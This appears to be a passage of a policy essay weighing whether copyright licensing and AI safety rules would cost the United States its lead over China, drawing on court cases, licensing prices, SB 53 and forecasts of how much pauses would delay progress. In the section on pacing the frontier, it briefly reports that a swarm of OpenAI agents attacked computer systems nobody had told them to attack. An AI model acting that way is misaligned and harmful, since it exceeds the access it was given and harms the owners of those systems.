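*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes something close to the experiment that OpenAI had dismissed. The team collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all either out of copyright or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. It includes research papers, open-source code, 40 million pages of American court decisions, patents back to 1782, British parliamentary debates, and transcripts of 470,000 hours of YouTube videos. They left out works whose licences forbid commercial use, collections whose licence labels they didn't trust, and text generated by models trained on unlicensed work.

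They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), one on 1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and the other on 2 trillion. Both performed about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Earlier collections of open text, such as the 0.85-terabyte Open License Corpus, had been too small or too low in quality to produce models this good.

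Kandpal and colleagues held size and computing budget roughly fixed, so their result is good evidence about the effect of the data, at least for small models. But the largest models are trained on far more text than the Common Pile contains. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of about four characters per token, the whole Common Pile comes to roughly 2 trillion tokens before filtering, or about an eighth of that amount. Developers have used still more data since. The experiment refutes the claim that useful models are impossible without unlicensed work, but it leaves open whether a frontier model can be built without such work.

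A Swiss project came closer to that scale under a looser rule. In September 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They used ordinary web pages but excluded sites whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including older copies of those sites. Most of the remaining pages were still unlicensed, so Apertus tests an opt-out rule like Europe's, not a rule requiring permission. It was competitive with other fully open models but well short of the best commercial ones.

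In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues measured the effect of the opt-out rule by training small models with and without the blocked pages. The models' general knowledge barely declined, but performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where the blocked sites included major publishers. That loss is real, but it occurs where a few large owners control much of the text and a developer can most easily buy a licence.

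Researchers have found some gain from training on books. Javier de la Rosa and colleagues, working on Norwegian models in 2024, found that adding books and newspapers improved overall scores, though fiction seemed, if anything, to lower them. Stella Jia and Abhishek Nagaraj tested leading models on nearly 13,000 books and found that the models were better at filling in missing names in books from Books3, a pirated collection, especially the less popular books. This shows that training on a book teaches a model about that book, but it is much weaker evidence that the model reasons or writes code better.

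In evidence that thirteen authors obtained when they sued Meta, one employee called books the best resource they could think of. Meta's lawyers argued in the same case that any single book changed a model's performance by less than 0.06%, an effect indistinguishable from noise. Both can be true, because many books together can improve a model substantially even if no single book makes a measurable difference. If the small effect of each book justified not paying its author, a company could use every book for free.

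### What paying would cost

That lawsuit, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), also contains the best public record of a developer trying to pay for copyrighted work. According to Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California, Meta first wanted to license books, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Negotiations with several major publishers went badly. Publishers generally didn't own the right to license books for AI training, because authors had kept it, and no organisation could sell those rights for many authors at once. Publishers that did own the right held it only for certain regions. Some publishers never answered, and only one quoted a price.

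In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis, a "shadow library" of pirated books, to test whether books improved its models, and planned to seek licences if they did. In the spring of 2023, after the question was escalated to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It confirmed that Library Genesis held most of the books publishers had been offering, then stopped trying to license them.

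The obstacles to licensing were real, and a company that wanted a million books in 2023 could not have bought the rights from one seller. But Meta gave up on licensing when it had a free substitute, so we can't infer from the episode how long licensing would have taken, or what it would have cost, if the substitute had been off limits. Rights holders also had little reason to organise while developers could take the books without paying.

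In late 2024 HarperCollins offered its authors a deal under which a technology company would pay $5,000 per title for a three-year license, split between author and publisher. At that price Meta's $100 million would have licensed about 20,000 books. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the class action by authors, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval that month, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as in settlement. The trade associations had warned of a trillion dollars, about 700 times the settlement amount.

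The settlement is a poor guide to the price of training data, though, because it wasn't a price for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, but he did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. He also ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy print books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages, as it had later done with millions of books, many of them second-hand. At an assumed $20 a copy, buying 480,000 books would cost less than $10 million, under a hundredth of the settlement, plus the cost of scanning. Dario Amodei had complained about the inconvenience of getting books lawfully, calling it a "legal/practice/business slog".

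Buying and scanning books is enough only if training is fair use. If it isn't, and a developer has to license every book at the HarperCollins price, 480,000 books would cost $2.4 billion, and seven million, the upper figure in the trade associations' brief, would cost $35 billion. The Northern District of California quotes Meta's forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. The smaller bill is about 0.5% of the low forecast, and the larger is just under 8%. But Meta expected $2 to $3 billion from generative AI in 2025, so even the smaller bill would take most of a year's revenue, and a start-up with no revenue couldn't pay it.

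Books are also easier to license than web pages. About two-thirds of the training text for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Those pages have millions of owners, most of whom a developer could never identify. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote a model's training text would cost billions of dollars even at low wages. The largest companies could afford that, but finding the people would be harder, so the companies' case for free use is much stronger for forum posts than for novels.

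### Countries with freer rules

Japan and Singapore both let AI developers copy copyrighted work without permission, but neither country has produced a frontier model, which suggests that free use alone doesn't decide who leads in AI. Since 2019, Japan has allowed copying for data analysis, commercial or not, unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021. Developers there need lawful access to the work, but owners can't use a contract to override the exception.

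The two leaders, the United States and China, have no such statute. American developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services tell developers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, but DeepSeek's million e-books suggest that enforcement is weak. Lehane's complaint about China's "unfettered access" to data describes practice there better than the rules do.

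This comparison shows that a generous exception isn't enough to produce leading models. It can't show that an exception makes no difference, because Japan and Singapore also have far less computing capacity and venture capital than the United States. Where American companies choose to train is slightly better evidence. Since 2019 any of them could have trained in Japan without the legal risk that the trade associations called ruinous, but they have mostly trained in the United States. Either they expected to win on fair use or the risk mattered less to them than power, chips and staff. A company that lost on fair use could still move its training abroad, which limits how much refusing the exemption would hurt the company and how much it would help authors.

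The British government, eager for AI investment, has twice proposed a copyright exception for data mining without enacting it. In 2022 it announced an exception for data mining for any purpose, then dropped it the next year after protests from musicians and publishers. In December 2024 it proposed a new exception that let rights holders opt out. Of those who answered the consultation questionnaire, 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's proposal. Those figures mostly reflect who chose to reply, and creators had organised. Parliament then required ministers to publish an economic assessment of the options, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

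Two European judgments from November 2025 show how much depends on where a developer trains. In London, Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI, whose image generator was trained on Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it couldn't prove the training took place in Britain, and the judge held that the model itself was not an infringing copy. A strict British rule on training would therefore have given British companies a reason to train elsewhere without stopping anyone from selling the resulting models in Britain. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA won against OpenAI after the court found that a model able to recite song lyrics contained copies of them.

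*Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act aims to stop countries from competing through weaker copyright rules. The recital says that any company offering a general-purpose model in Europe should comply with EU copyright rules wherever it trained the model, so that nobody gains an advantage in the European market from lower standards elsewhere. This rule covers DeepSeek as much as OpenAI, which removes most of the competitive objection within Europe. However, it does not affect sales in the rest of the world, and a recital guides how courts read a law without creating an obligation of its own.

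### What judges made of the argument

In American courts, the developer has to prove fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the developer took, and the effect on the market for the original. The country's need for the copying is not a separate factor, though judges may consider public benefits under the fourth.

In the case against Meta, Judge Chhabria called it "ridiculous" to suggest that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology. A company that loses on fair use can keep copying if it gets permission, he wrote, and companies that expect to earn billions or trillions will find a way to pay if the works are as necessary as they say. Switching to public-domain books instead would show that they hadn't needed the copyrighted ones so badly. He accepted that AI companies might move "somewhat more slowly" or make somewhat less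 money, so in the terms of the first section he rejected "impossible" but conceded "slower" and "dearer".

Chhabria thought Meta could pay to use the books, but he let it copy them for free because the ruling depended on whether the authors were harmed, and they hadn't proved that they were. They had argued mainly that Meta deprived them of licence fees. He held that this loss didn't count, because any copier could have paid a fee, so counting unpaid fees as harm would defeat every fair use defence. He thought authors would often win by arguing market dilution, meaning that a model trained on books could produce endless competing ones and so take sales from human authors. But these authors had offered no real evidence of it.

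Two days earlier, Alsup had rejected the dilution argument. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing works and which copyright doesn't forbid. Both judges, who sit in the same district, found training highly transformative, meaning that it puts the work to a new purpose, but they disagreed about whether such competition counts as harm under copyright law.

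Judge Chhabria wrote in his Northern District of California order that training a model for nonprofit purposes "like national security or medical research" might be fair use even if it did some harm to the market. That would protect a model that a government laboratory built for defence, but it wouldn't obviously protect a consumer chatbot whose maker also sells to the army.

Ross Intelligence made the national argument most directly, though the facts of its case were unfavourable. The small company built a search engine for lawyers and trained it on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court decisions. The contractor drew the questions from headnotes, the summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Thomson Reuters sued, and Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in its favour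 in February 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he found that the harm to Westlaw's market outweighed the public benefit of Ross's tool.

On appeal, Ross argued in its September 2025 brief that its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress" and increased access to justice, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). In March 2026 it went further, writing to the judges that Anthropic's new lawsuit against the Defense Department confirmed that fair use in AI training was "paramount" to national security. Ross reasoned that the government relies heavily on AI models and that models need training data, as Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) explains. Both statements are true, but they don't connect the government's models to the headnotes that Ross had copied.

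In the transcript of the Third Circuit's June hearing in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves asked Ross's lawyer whether the company could have written its questions from the court decisions themselves, which belong to the public. He said it could have. By its own account, Ross had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, a quantity people could have written from scratch.

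Ross drew the judges' attention to the Justice Department's statement when it appeared in September. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement didn't support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. On 29 September the court ruled against Ross, in the first American appeal decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote that it was "an ordinary copyright case" about a company that had copied a competitor's material for a very similar purpose, though Ross's framing made it seem to concern the future of AI legal technology.

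The court also distinguished need from convenience. Earlier decisions had allowed companies to copy software when they had no other way to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Ross had about ten million free court decisions to work from but used the headnotes because they were quicker. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Necessity therefore matters in copyright law, but it means that the copier had no other way to make this particular use, not that the use might serve a national goal.

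A few months earlier, the same court had taken public benefit seriously in a case about a website that posted building standards which governments had written into law. It found a "clear and significant" benefit in letting people read the law, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v UpCodes Inc* (2026). The copying itself provided that benefit. Ross's users, by contrast, never saw the headnotes and could have had the same service from a tool trained without them.

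The reach of the Ross ruling is disputed. The system in that case retrieved passages and wrote nothing, and the judges stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Rights holders think the reasoning will apply to generative AI too. Madigan (2026) makes this argument for the Copyright Alliance, which represents creators, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

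A more direct test is the litigation against OpenAI in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling suits by newspapers, authors and others together. The Justice Department filed a statement of interest as the litigation was entering summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide without a trial. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that the department described AI as critical to American national security capabilities and called market dilution a "deeply flawed" theory. The Copyright Office, also part of the federal government, had taken a different view in a draft report in May 2025. It thought some commercial training went beyond fair use and recommended leaving the licensing market to develop.

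The department is surely right that the armed forces need good AI. But a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, already lets the government and contractors acting for it use a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, and the owner's remedy is to claim reasonable compensation from the United States. Anyone who defends free commercial training on copyrighted work on national security grounds has to explain why that isn't enough.

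### The best case for the companies

The strongest defenders of fair use in training don't rest their case on the claim that AI development will otherwise stop. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, a law professor's largely approving account of the Justice Department's filing, highlights its distinction between training a model and what the model later produces. An author can sue if a model reproduces their novel, but on this view, learning how English sentences work takes nothing that copyright protects. Someone who accepts this view doesn't need an indispensability argument, because training breaks no rule from which developers would need an exemption. Chhabria had considered an earlier article by Sag on market dilution and disagreed with it.

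Not all of Ross's defenders profit from AI. Lobby groups for technology companies, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (2025), filed a brief supporting Ross, but so did the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a civil liberties group, together with library associations and the Internet Archive. After the ruling, Authors Alliance complained in the headline of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got "merger" wrong and done a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, nobody may own the expression, since owning it would amount to owning the idea. A headnote that states a point of law in a sentence is a natural candidate for merger. If companies can own large numbers of short factual statements, this burdens libraries and researchers as well as AI developers.

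Small developers have a good argument too. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the case. A licensing system that required billions in advance would shield Google and Meta from firms that might compete with them. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in saying so because it invests in such firms, but the point is still true. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, whose members include content creators, says that fair licensing helps to maintain America's leadership in AI, but it has no better evidence for that than the companies have for the opposite.

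The argument that Chinese developers will copy the work anyway is sound, but it doesn't establish how large a disadvantage licensing would create. That disadvantage is the cost of licences plus whatever a developer loses on works it can't license. For the largest companies, the figures above suggest that licensing books would cost little compared with what they expect to earn. Licensing could hurt them more on the open web, where owners are hard to find. Free use solves that problem, but so would a compulsory licence, under which anyone may use a work by paying a set rate into a common fund. American law already has a compulsory licence for musicians who record cover versions of songs.

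In December 2025 a committee of India's commerce ministry proposed a compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work to which they had lawful access, and owners could not refuse. One national body would collect royalties once a model began to earn money, so a start-up would owe little until it had sales. India's main technology trade association objected. Setting a fair rate and dividing the money among millions of owners would be hard. But developers would have all the data they have under fair use, so the only remaining argument for a copyright exemption would concern the size of the royalty.

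## Would safety rules cost a country its lead in AI?

Copyright rules mainly cost developers money, but safety rules can also delay them. Politicians have this delay in mind when they say that regulation would lose the race with China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked AI companies and governments to slow the rate at which models improve. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack. Under his proposal, companies would keep developing models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

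Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson replied the next day. Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails" on AI, and Johnson wanted the companies to take the lead on safety. Neither said how long a rule would delay companies, which would vary from one rule to another.

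### The rules themselves

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors every year. The attorney general could have sued them when a violation led to serious harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's sponsor that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected mainly that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them for something risky, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

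A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the disclosure requirements and dropped most of the rest. The largest developers must publish their safety policies and report serious incidents to the state, and may not punish whistleblowers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Developers don't need approval before training or releasing a model, so the law seems unlikely to cause a long delay.

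Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company asked for so little because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to justify mandatory testing, with government power to block a release, as in aviation.

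Opponents of state AI rules have tried to block them all at once. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move to pre-empt state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

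Congress has since considered narrower versions. A House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Congress had passed neither by early December. Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterm elections, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard.

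The competitiveness argument for pre-emption correctly holds that complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. This supports replacing state rules with an equally strict federal rule, which would remove the duplication and keep the protection, whereas the ten-year ban on state rules would have removed both. Duplication is a small problem for frontier safety laws, because California, New York and the main federal proposals require much the same documents. It is a bigger problem for laws on hiring, insurance or schools, where the states differ.

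China regulates its AI developers too. Since 2023, companies there have had to register public chatbots with the government and pass a security assessment, which is largely about censorship. Rules can change the lead only if they burden one country's developers more than the other's, yet American politicians who warn about China seldom mention China's rules.

### What compliance costs

The most explicit estimate of what laws like SB 53 would cost comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He puts America's compute at ten times China's. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already test models for dangerous abilities, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year by his estimate. He allows a large company $25 million for the same work, which is a thousandth or less of the $25 to $75 billion he forecasts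 for training GPT-6.

People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He adds another 1% for the rules that campaigners are likely to want next, such as outside audits and location checks on chips. With both costs included, an American developer that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best could train one 10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8 times bigger.

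It's possible to turn that into time. Alexander reckons that a tenfold compute advantage is worth one to two years. If each multiplication of compute buys a proportional amount of time, a rule that raises training costs by a fraction *c* costs

*t* = *T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*)

where *T* is 12 to 24 months. At 2%, *t* is three to six days. If Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten and the rules add 20%, it is one to two months, which would be a noticeable part of a lead of four to nine months but wouldn't end it.

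The calculation depends on the 1% figure, which is a guess by unnamed insiders, but that guess would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the cost of these particular laws threatened the lead. Alexander also compares the laws with chip exports, citing an estimate that selling advanced chips freely to China would cut the American compute advantage to about twofold. That loss would be a much greater concern than a 2% cost.

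He thinks safety rules might even widen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, and Chinese spies are among the thieves American companies have most reason to fear. This is plausible, though requiring companies to describe their security is weaker than requiring them to have it.

The cost estimates for Europe's AI Act are better documented, but they cover a different kind of rule. The Act puts its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost the supplier of an average high-risk system, priced at €170,000, about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or between 5% and 9% of the price in total. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the law, predicted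 that it would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

The think tank had relied on a figure of 17% from a study prepared for the Commission. Andrea Renda, who worked on that study, and two colleagues replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only if the company had none of the required procedures in place. They were right about what the figure meant, but the same study found that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. That cost would be negligible for OpenAI but might put a start-up with ten employees out of business.

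### What delay costs

The main weakness of Alexander's calculation is that it counts delay as an expense. A developer with more money can buy more chips, but it can't buy back a month spent waiting for an inspector. By his own conversion between time and money, delaying everything by one month does as much damage as a 10% to 21% rise in training costs, which is five to ten times what he allowed for all the rules together. So the important question about a safety rule is whether it makes developers wait and, if so, what they can do in the meantime.

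For example, in November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, until January. In the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

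The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran the six-week delay through its model of AI progress. The model's median estimate was that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The postponement is short because Anthropic's staff and existing models kept finding better methods during the delay, and the training run that starts in January can use them.

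This is good evidence against the common assumption that a rule holding up one step for six weeks sets a company back six weeks. It is much weaker evidence that rules in general do little competitive harm. The estimate of two to three days comes from a model, and there is no observed outcome yet to check it against. Anthropic chose which step to delay and when, and a regulator might choose worse. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, and a company could lose customers to OpenAI in six weeks without changing that date. It also leaves out other things Anthropic did at the time. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models to safety work.

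The six weeks can be useful even if they cause only a small delay. If Anthropic uses them to make its weights harder to steal, the added security lasts after the delay has disappeared, and it also helps protect the American lead.

A recurring delay sets a country back far more. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly stronger model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence (ASI).

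| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and paperwork adding 2% to training costs | 3 to 6 days | Calculated from Alexander's figures |
| One pretraining run six weeks late, research continuing | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence | Lifland; Gould and Bostock |
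| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

The 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to each generation of AI models, and each generation helps to build the next. The delay is still limited to months because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. All the figures for waiting periods come from one family of forecasting models, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them, and Lifland stresses that the medians summarise very wide distributions.

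A delay of 126 days, a little over four months, would erase a four-month lead and roughly halve a nine-month one if Chinese developers had the same date to aim at and didn't depend on American models at all. If half of their progress depended on American work, the loss would be about two months. Johnson's warning therefore has some force against the waiting period, at least if America adopts it alone, and almost none against SB 53.

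Amodei's more ambitious claim is harder to defend. In the September essay he suggested that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could take this time without sacrificing the United States' lead. If America leads by nine months and half of China's progress depends on America's, a one-year slowdown leaves America three months ahead and a two-year one leaves it three months behind. On these assumptions, his claim holds only if China also slows down or if tighter controls on chips and on the copying of models widen the lead in the meantime. He asks for both, but governments have to deliver them.

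Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants. That also makes it less dangerous to the American lead. Lifland, who would like a much longer slowdown, agrees that America can't manage one alone. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the lead, and concludes that Washington should pause and try hard to negotiate with Beijing. Johnson might agree that the lead is too short but still reject negotiation.

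Blocking the sale of a finished model is different, since research can continue behind closed doors. Parekh (2026) says in *'All Together Now' in AI*, a newsletter, that in June 2026 the Trump administration took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. If this is accurate, officials who warn that regulation loses the AI race were willing to accept a few weeks' interruption when they thought the danger justified it.

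### What happened to start-ups under Europe's data law

Investors may also hold back because they can't tell what a law will require or what a company might have to pay in damages. Nobody has measured this effect for AI safety rules because they are too new. The best evidence that digital rules can do economic harm comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018.

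Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. They found in a 2018 working paper that the number of deals in Europe fell by about 18% relative to America, and the average amount raised per deal by about 40%. These are large effects, but the study covers only the first few months, when uncertainty was greatest. The comparison can also exaggerate Europe's loss, because money that an investor moves from Berlin to Boston counts twice, as a fall in Europe and a rise in America. Such a move is still the kind of harm that matters to an argument about national competitiveness.

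Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that in the long run the law would cut both total app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. Nobody knows at launch which apps will become popular, so a rule that halves the number of new apps also prevents some that would have succeeded.

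Mert Demirer and colleagues used records from a large cloud-computing provider to study established companies. After the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American firms and did 15% less processing. The effect was like that of a 20% rise in the price of data.

The law was meant to prevent some of the lost activity. If an app that survived only by selling its users' locations shuts down, its owner loses, but everyone else may benefit. None of these studies puts a value on privacy, but they do refute the claim that digital regulation is harmless to innovation.

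Evidence from the GDPR is more relevant to some AI safety rules than to others. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles personal data, from airlines to two-person app studios, while SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Colorado AI Act of 2024 is a closer American parallel to the GDPR, and Alexander attacks it in the same essay where he defends SB 53. It required schools, hospitals and employers that use AI for important decisions to carry out yearly assessments for discrimination and to offer people an appeal. He expects laws like this to scare small organisations away from AI, and he thinks China is most likely to win in everyday applications. Colorado's legislature postponed the law before it took effect.

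If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain from spreading a technology widely, then rules on ordinary users deserve more suspicion than rules on frontier laboratories. Yet most warnings about China concern the laboratories.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks argues that safety rules would favor the largest AI companies. In VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He writes that risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

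The economic argument is sound, for the same reason that copyright licences would hurt start-ups more than Google. The GDPR is a precedent. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the law took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% for European visitors. The market for those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share.

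One answer is to exempt small developers. SB 53 does so through a revenue threshold, and Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A company that fine-tunes a small model to process its own invoices would not have to do anything. VandeHei and Allen answer that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of safeguards. These answers conflict because a law that covers small models burdens start-ups. Advocates have to choose for each rule, and Amodei's threshold spares start-ups but leaves out some dangerous models.

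Sacks's charge is also hard to reconcile with his warning in June that overregulation could end America's lead over China. If big laboratories can absorb the cost of the rules, the rules won't slow the companies that hold the lead. He can keep both claims only by arguing that the lead depends on small companies, perhaps because they spread AI through the economy or because one of them will make the next breakthrough. That argument is respectable, but it supports a generous threshold that exempts small companies, not the absence of any rule for OpenAI.

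He thinks companies that want to slow down should do so on their own. He told Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "go ahead" and stop pretending they needed permission, adding that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic has shown that a company can slow down on its own, but it then risks falling behind rivals that don't. Amodei wants a law because it would bind every American developer at once without changing which ones are ahead. A law wouldn't help against China, but it would remove the reason for American companies to cut corners to compete with each other.

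Sacks prefers product liability to government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). The EU's strict product liability rules, which cover software, start on 9 December 2026. Liability doesn't make developers wait for permission, so it threatens a country's lead less than licensing would. But it brings the uncertainty that the trade associations called ruinous in the copyright cases, and a start-up can insure itself against a lawsuit less easily than Google can.

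Anthropic clearly has a stake in the rules it proposes, and Sacks's point about who can afford them is also clear. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, sensibly supports regulation but objects to letting the companies design it.

### Europe delays, and OpenAI stays

The competitiveness argument has already changed one major AI law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend the main parts of the AI Act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, author of the EU's report on competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until officials better understood their drawbacks. In November the Commission gave way and proposed moving most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December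 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028. Parliament and the member states settled on those dates in the spring of 2026.

The case for this delay was better than the slogans around it. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, so firms faced a deadline for requirements that nobody had fully spelled out. Delay addresses that problem because a firm can plan for a fixed date and a written standard. The argument doesn't support dropping the duties once the standards exist.

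The delay also had little to do with building the best models. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Europe postponed the rules for people who use AI. The GDPR studies suggest that these rules could do the most economic damage, but they also protect job applicants and borrowers.

Companies can also press a government by threatening to leave. In May 2023, while Parliament was still working on the Act, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but "if we can't comply we will cease operating" in Europe. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. That September OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. The Act became law in 2024, and in July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Meta refused to sign but continued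 to do business in Europe.

Altman's warning was conditional, so staying did not break his word. The law also changed after he spoke. OpenAI had lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, according to documents that *Time* magazine published in June 2023, and the final Act does not classify them that way. The warning may have been part of a negotiation that OpenAI partly won.

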